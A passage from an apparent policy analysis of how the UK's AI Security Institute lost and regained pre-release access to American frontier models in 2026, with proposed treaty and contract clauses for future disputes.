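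The British government's approach to disclosure would make compliance harder to monitor. Asked which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government gives no running commentary on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That answer protects commercial secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to notice when access has stopped. The government does publish totals, however. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that it had told Parliament three months earlier that AISI had tested more than 30 models. It could publish regular totals for each partner without disclosing secrets.

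### The pause of the Technology Prosperity Deal

The United States suspended work on its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in December 2025, three months after the two governments signed the memorandum. British officials attributed the suspension to American demands for concessions on food safety rules and on trade in farm and industrial goods, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Neither government accused the other of failing to do what the memorandum described.

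The United States needed no legal ground to pause the memorandum, because it was non-binding. The memorandum's start also depended on progress in the wider trade deal, so American negotiators could present the pause as consistent with the text. They did not have to give the written notice that ends the memorandum, because they were only pausing it. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office responded that active conversations were continuing and that governments naturally put their own interests first.

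The BBC reported that the pause in the deal probably did not affect the investment of about $40 billion that American companies had announced in Britain. The Network still met in San Diego in the month of the pause, so technical cooperation on AI with the Americans continued in at least one setting.

In February 2026 the two governments tentatively resumed work, according to a Financial Times report that CNA relayed. Senior officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, which did not mention AI.

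For a drafter, the episode is mainly about what to bundle with AI testing. Officials had put AI testing in the same document as nuclear reactors and quantum computing and tied all of it to a trade negotiation. This gave the American side something valuable to withhold when it wanted concessions on food standards. A broad package can also protect a small item inside it, because a government has more to lose by walking away, but it did not do so here because the United States could suspend everything while losing little.

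### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

For most of its existence, AISI had seen the leading American models before the public did. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then, the US government had begun to control who else could use such models.

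On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a legal order under the government's export-control powers. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

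The administration also used requests. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August, developers needed official approval for their lists of early users. The White House called participation voluntary, but sources in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* disagreed.

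#### What the White House asked and on what authority

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and AISI was not one of them. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations." According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

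A possible reason for Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The reports do not date the request, so it is likely but not certain that this was Anthropic's reason.

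The companies could lawfully have refused the request. None of the accounts mentions a statute, directive or formal order behind it. Congress created the office of National Cyber Director in 2021 to advise the President and coordinate cybersecurity policy, but did not give it power to tell private companies whom they may deal with. Executive Order 14409 did not add that power, because its scheme for early US access is voluntary.

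The companies had strong reasons to comply. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story, says they had to choose between withholding the models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had received a binding export order three months earlier and was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. RUSI had observed in the summer that the government can also compel companies to provide what they offer voluntarily. A request from officials who could turn it into an order has much of the same effect as an order.

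#### What AISI still received

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He also wrote that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The breadth of that restriction made the exclusion look less like a judgment on AISI, but it also meant that Britain's partnership with CAISI had not secured it better treatment than other foreign countries.

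The early test of Astra is hard to reconcile with the American official's claim, which Mint also reported, that US review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model." Both can be true if American testers saw Astra before AISI did. Officials may also have applied the policy unevenly or adopted it later than the quotation suggests.

On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the reports to mean that AISI would not get early access to new models from either company. AISI could still test any model on general sale. But public versions normally have their safeguards switched on, and testing after release is too late to warn the operators of vulnerable systems before attackers can use the model.

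#### How Britain regained access

On 12 October, 18 days after Politico's report, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He said its scientists were already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg's account, which NDTV Profit carried, describes this as a reversal of the American policy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits Narayan's lobbying, citing The Telegraph.

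The extent of the restoration is less clear than the headlines suggest. Narayan spoke of "retaining" access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan did not list every model under test, and the one he named came from Google, which was not a target of the reported request. It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan attributed the result to talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the UN General Assembly in New York. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

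Nobody is reported to have invoked the April 2024 memorandum or the Technology Prosperity Deal to resist the request or have it withdrawn. The British statement quoted by Business Standard mentions close work with the US government and companies but cites no document. De Zoete relied on AISI's "long-standing arrangements" with developers, not on its arrangements with CAISI.

This was probably deliberate. Both texts provide for joint work by the institutes, but as far as the published wording shows, neither contains a US undertaking to leave developers free to deal with AISI. British officials could have complained that the request was contrary to the spirit of the partnership, but they had no specific wording to cite.

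The dispute supports Verdier more than Slaughter. AISI and CAISI staff had tested models together and knew each other's work, the kind of relationship Slaughter expects to produce cooperation. But the request came from the cyber director's office, whose first concern was protecting American systems. Professional reputation could not restrain officials outside the network. The quick restoration is better evidence that mutual benefit secures compliance, although outsiders can only guess what persuaded the White House. Britain had a well-funded team of testers to offer, and both countries would suffer if a dangerous flaw went unnoticed.

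### Drafting for the next dispute

A better text could have made the change visible sooner, given British officials something specific to cite, and limited the damage, although no wording would have compelled the White House to give way.

The institutes could hold a review every six months to compare what each intended to do with what it did. For clause A, they could publish how many results each sent, how many arrived within 14 days and the general reasons for delay. This would be much more limited than a FATF evaluation, but it would give AISI's director a regular occasion to raise a problem before the press reports it. A fixed date also helps after an election or a change of minister, when new officials may not know the arrangement exists.

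**Contact points.** IOSCO's signatories name the officials who receive requests. The institutes need a second contact in the part of government that can interrupt their work, since CAISI did not make the September request and may not have been able to stop it. For the United States, that would mean the Office of the National Cyber Director and the export-control bureau. The text could provide:

- Each Participant intends to inform the other's contact point before it asks a developer to delay or refuse access to the other's institute, and to state the reason and the expected duration.

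The American side might resist this sentence because it restricts what the White House can do quietly. It could accept a softer version that allows notice to follow within a few days. Even under that version, AISI would have known in early September whether a company or a government had made the decision.

Each side should receive something it would miss if the other stopped cooperating. If AISI sends CAISI results from a biological-weapons test that CAISI lacks the staff to run, CAISI has a reason to keep sending its own results. The exchange should be frequent, because a partner that expects another useful report next month loses more by withholding one today. The institutes' cooperation is also safer in its own memorandum, separate from trade in food or steel. Negotiators can still link the subjects, but they will have to do so openly.

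**Direct agreements with developers.** Access to models comes from companies, so AISI should have its own agreement with each of them. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* commits the company to deeper work with AISI alongside research projects that benefit both sides. A binding contract would be firmer. Its most important sentence would be the exception:

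- The Developer may withhold access where a law or a binding government order prohibits it. If a government asks the Developer to withhold access without such an order, the Developer shall tell the Institute within two working days, unless the law forbids it to do so.

Under this wording a developer could not use an informal request as an excuse, and the US government would have to issue a formal order or drop the matter. Some companies would therefore refuse to sign. They might accept the duty to notify on its own, which is less burdensome and would still be useful. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), so AISI would be asking for firmer terms than the companies' own government appears to have.

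A contract cannot remove Britain's dependence on American companies. Britain has also sought other partners. For example, it announced a renewed partnership with Canada the day after Narayan's speech. Those partners can share expertise and staff, but they do not control the American models either.

An IOSCO signatory can leave on 30 days' written notice, and the memorandum continues to apply to requests it received before then. The institutes' exit clauses should likewise cover unfinished joint tests and the return of staff. They should also provide for suspension, because the United States paused the Technology Prosperity Deal without ending it. A side that suspends cooperation could say which activities it is stopping, continue the others and set a date to reconsider.

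Confidentiality has to continue after an institute withdraws from or pauses cooperation. If AISI still holds a developer's results when cooperation ends, a non-binding promise to protect them will give the developer little reassurance. The institutes should put that promise in their contracts with the developer so that the developer can enforce it.
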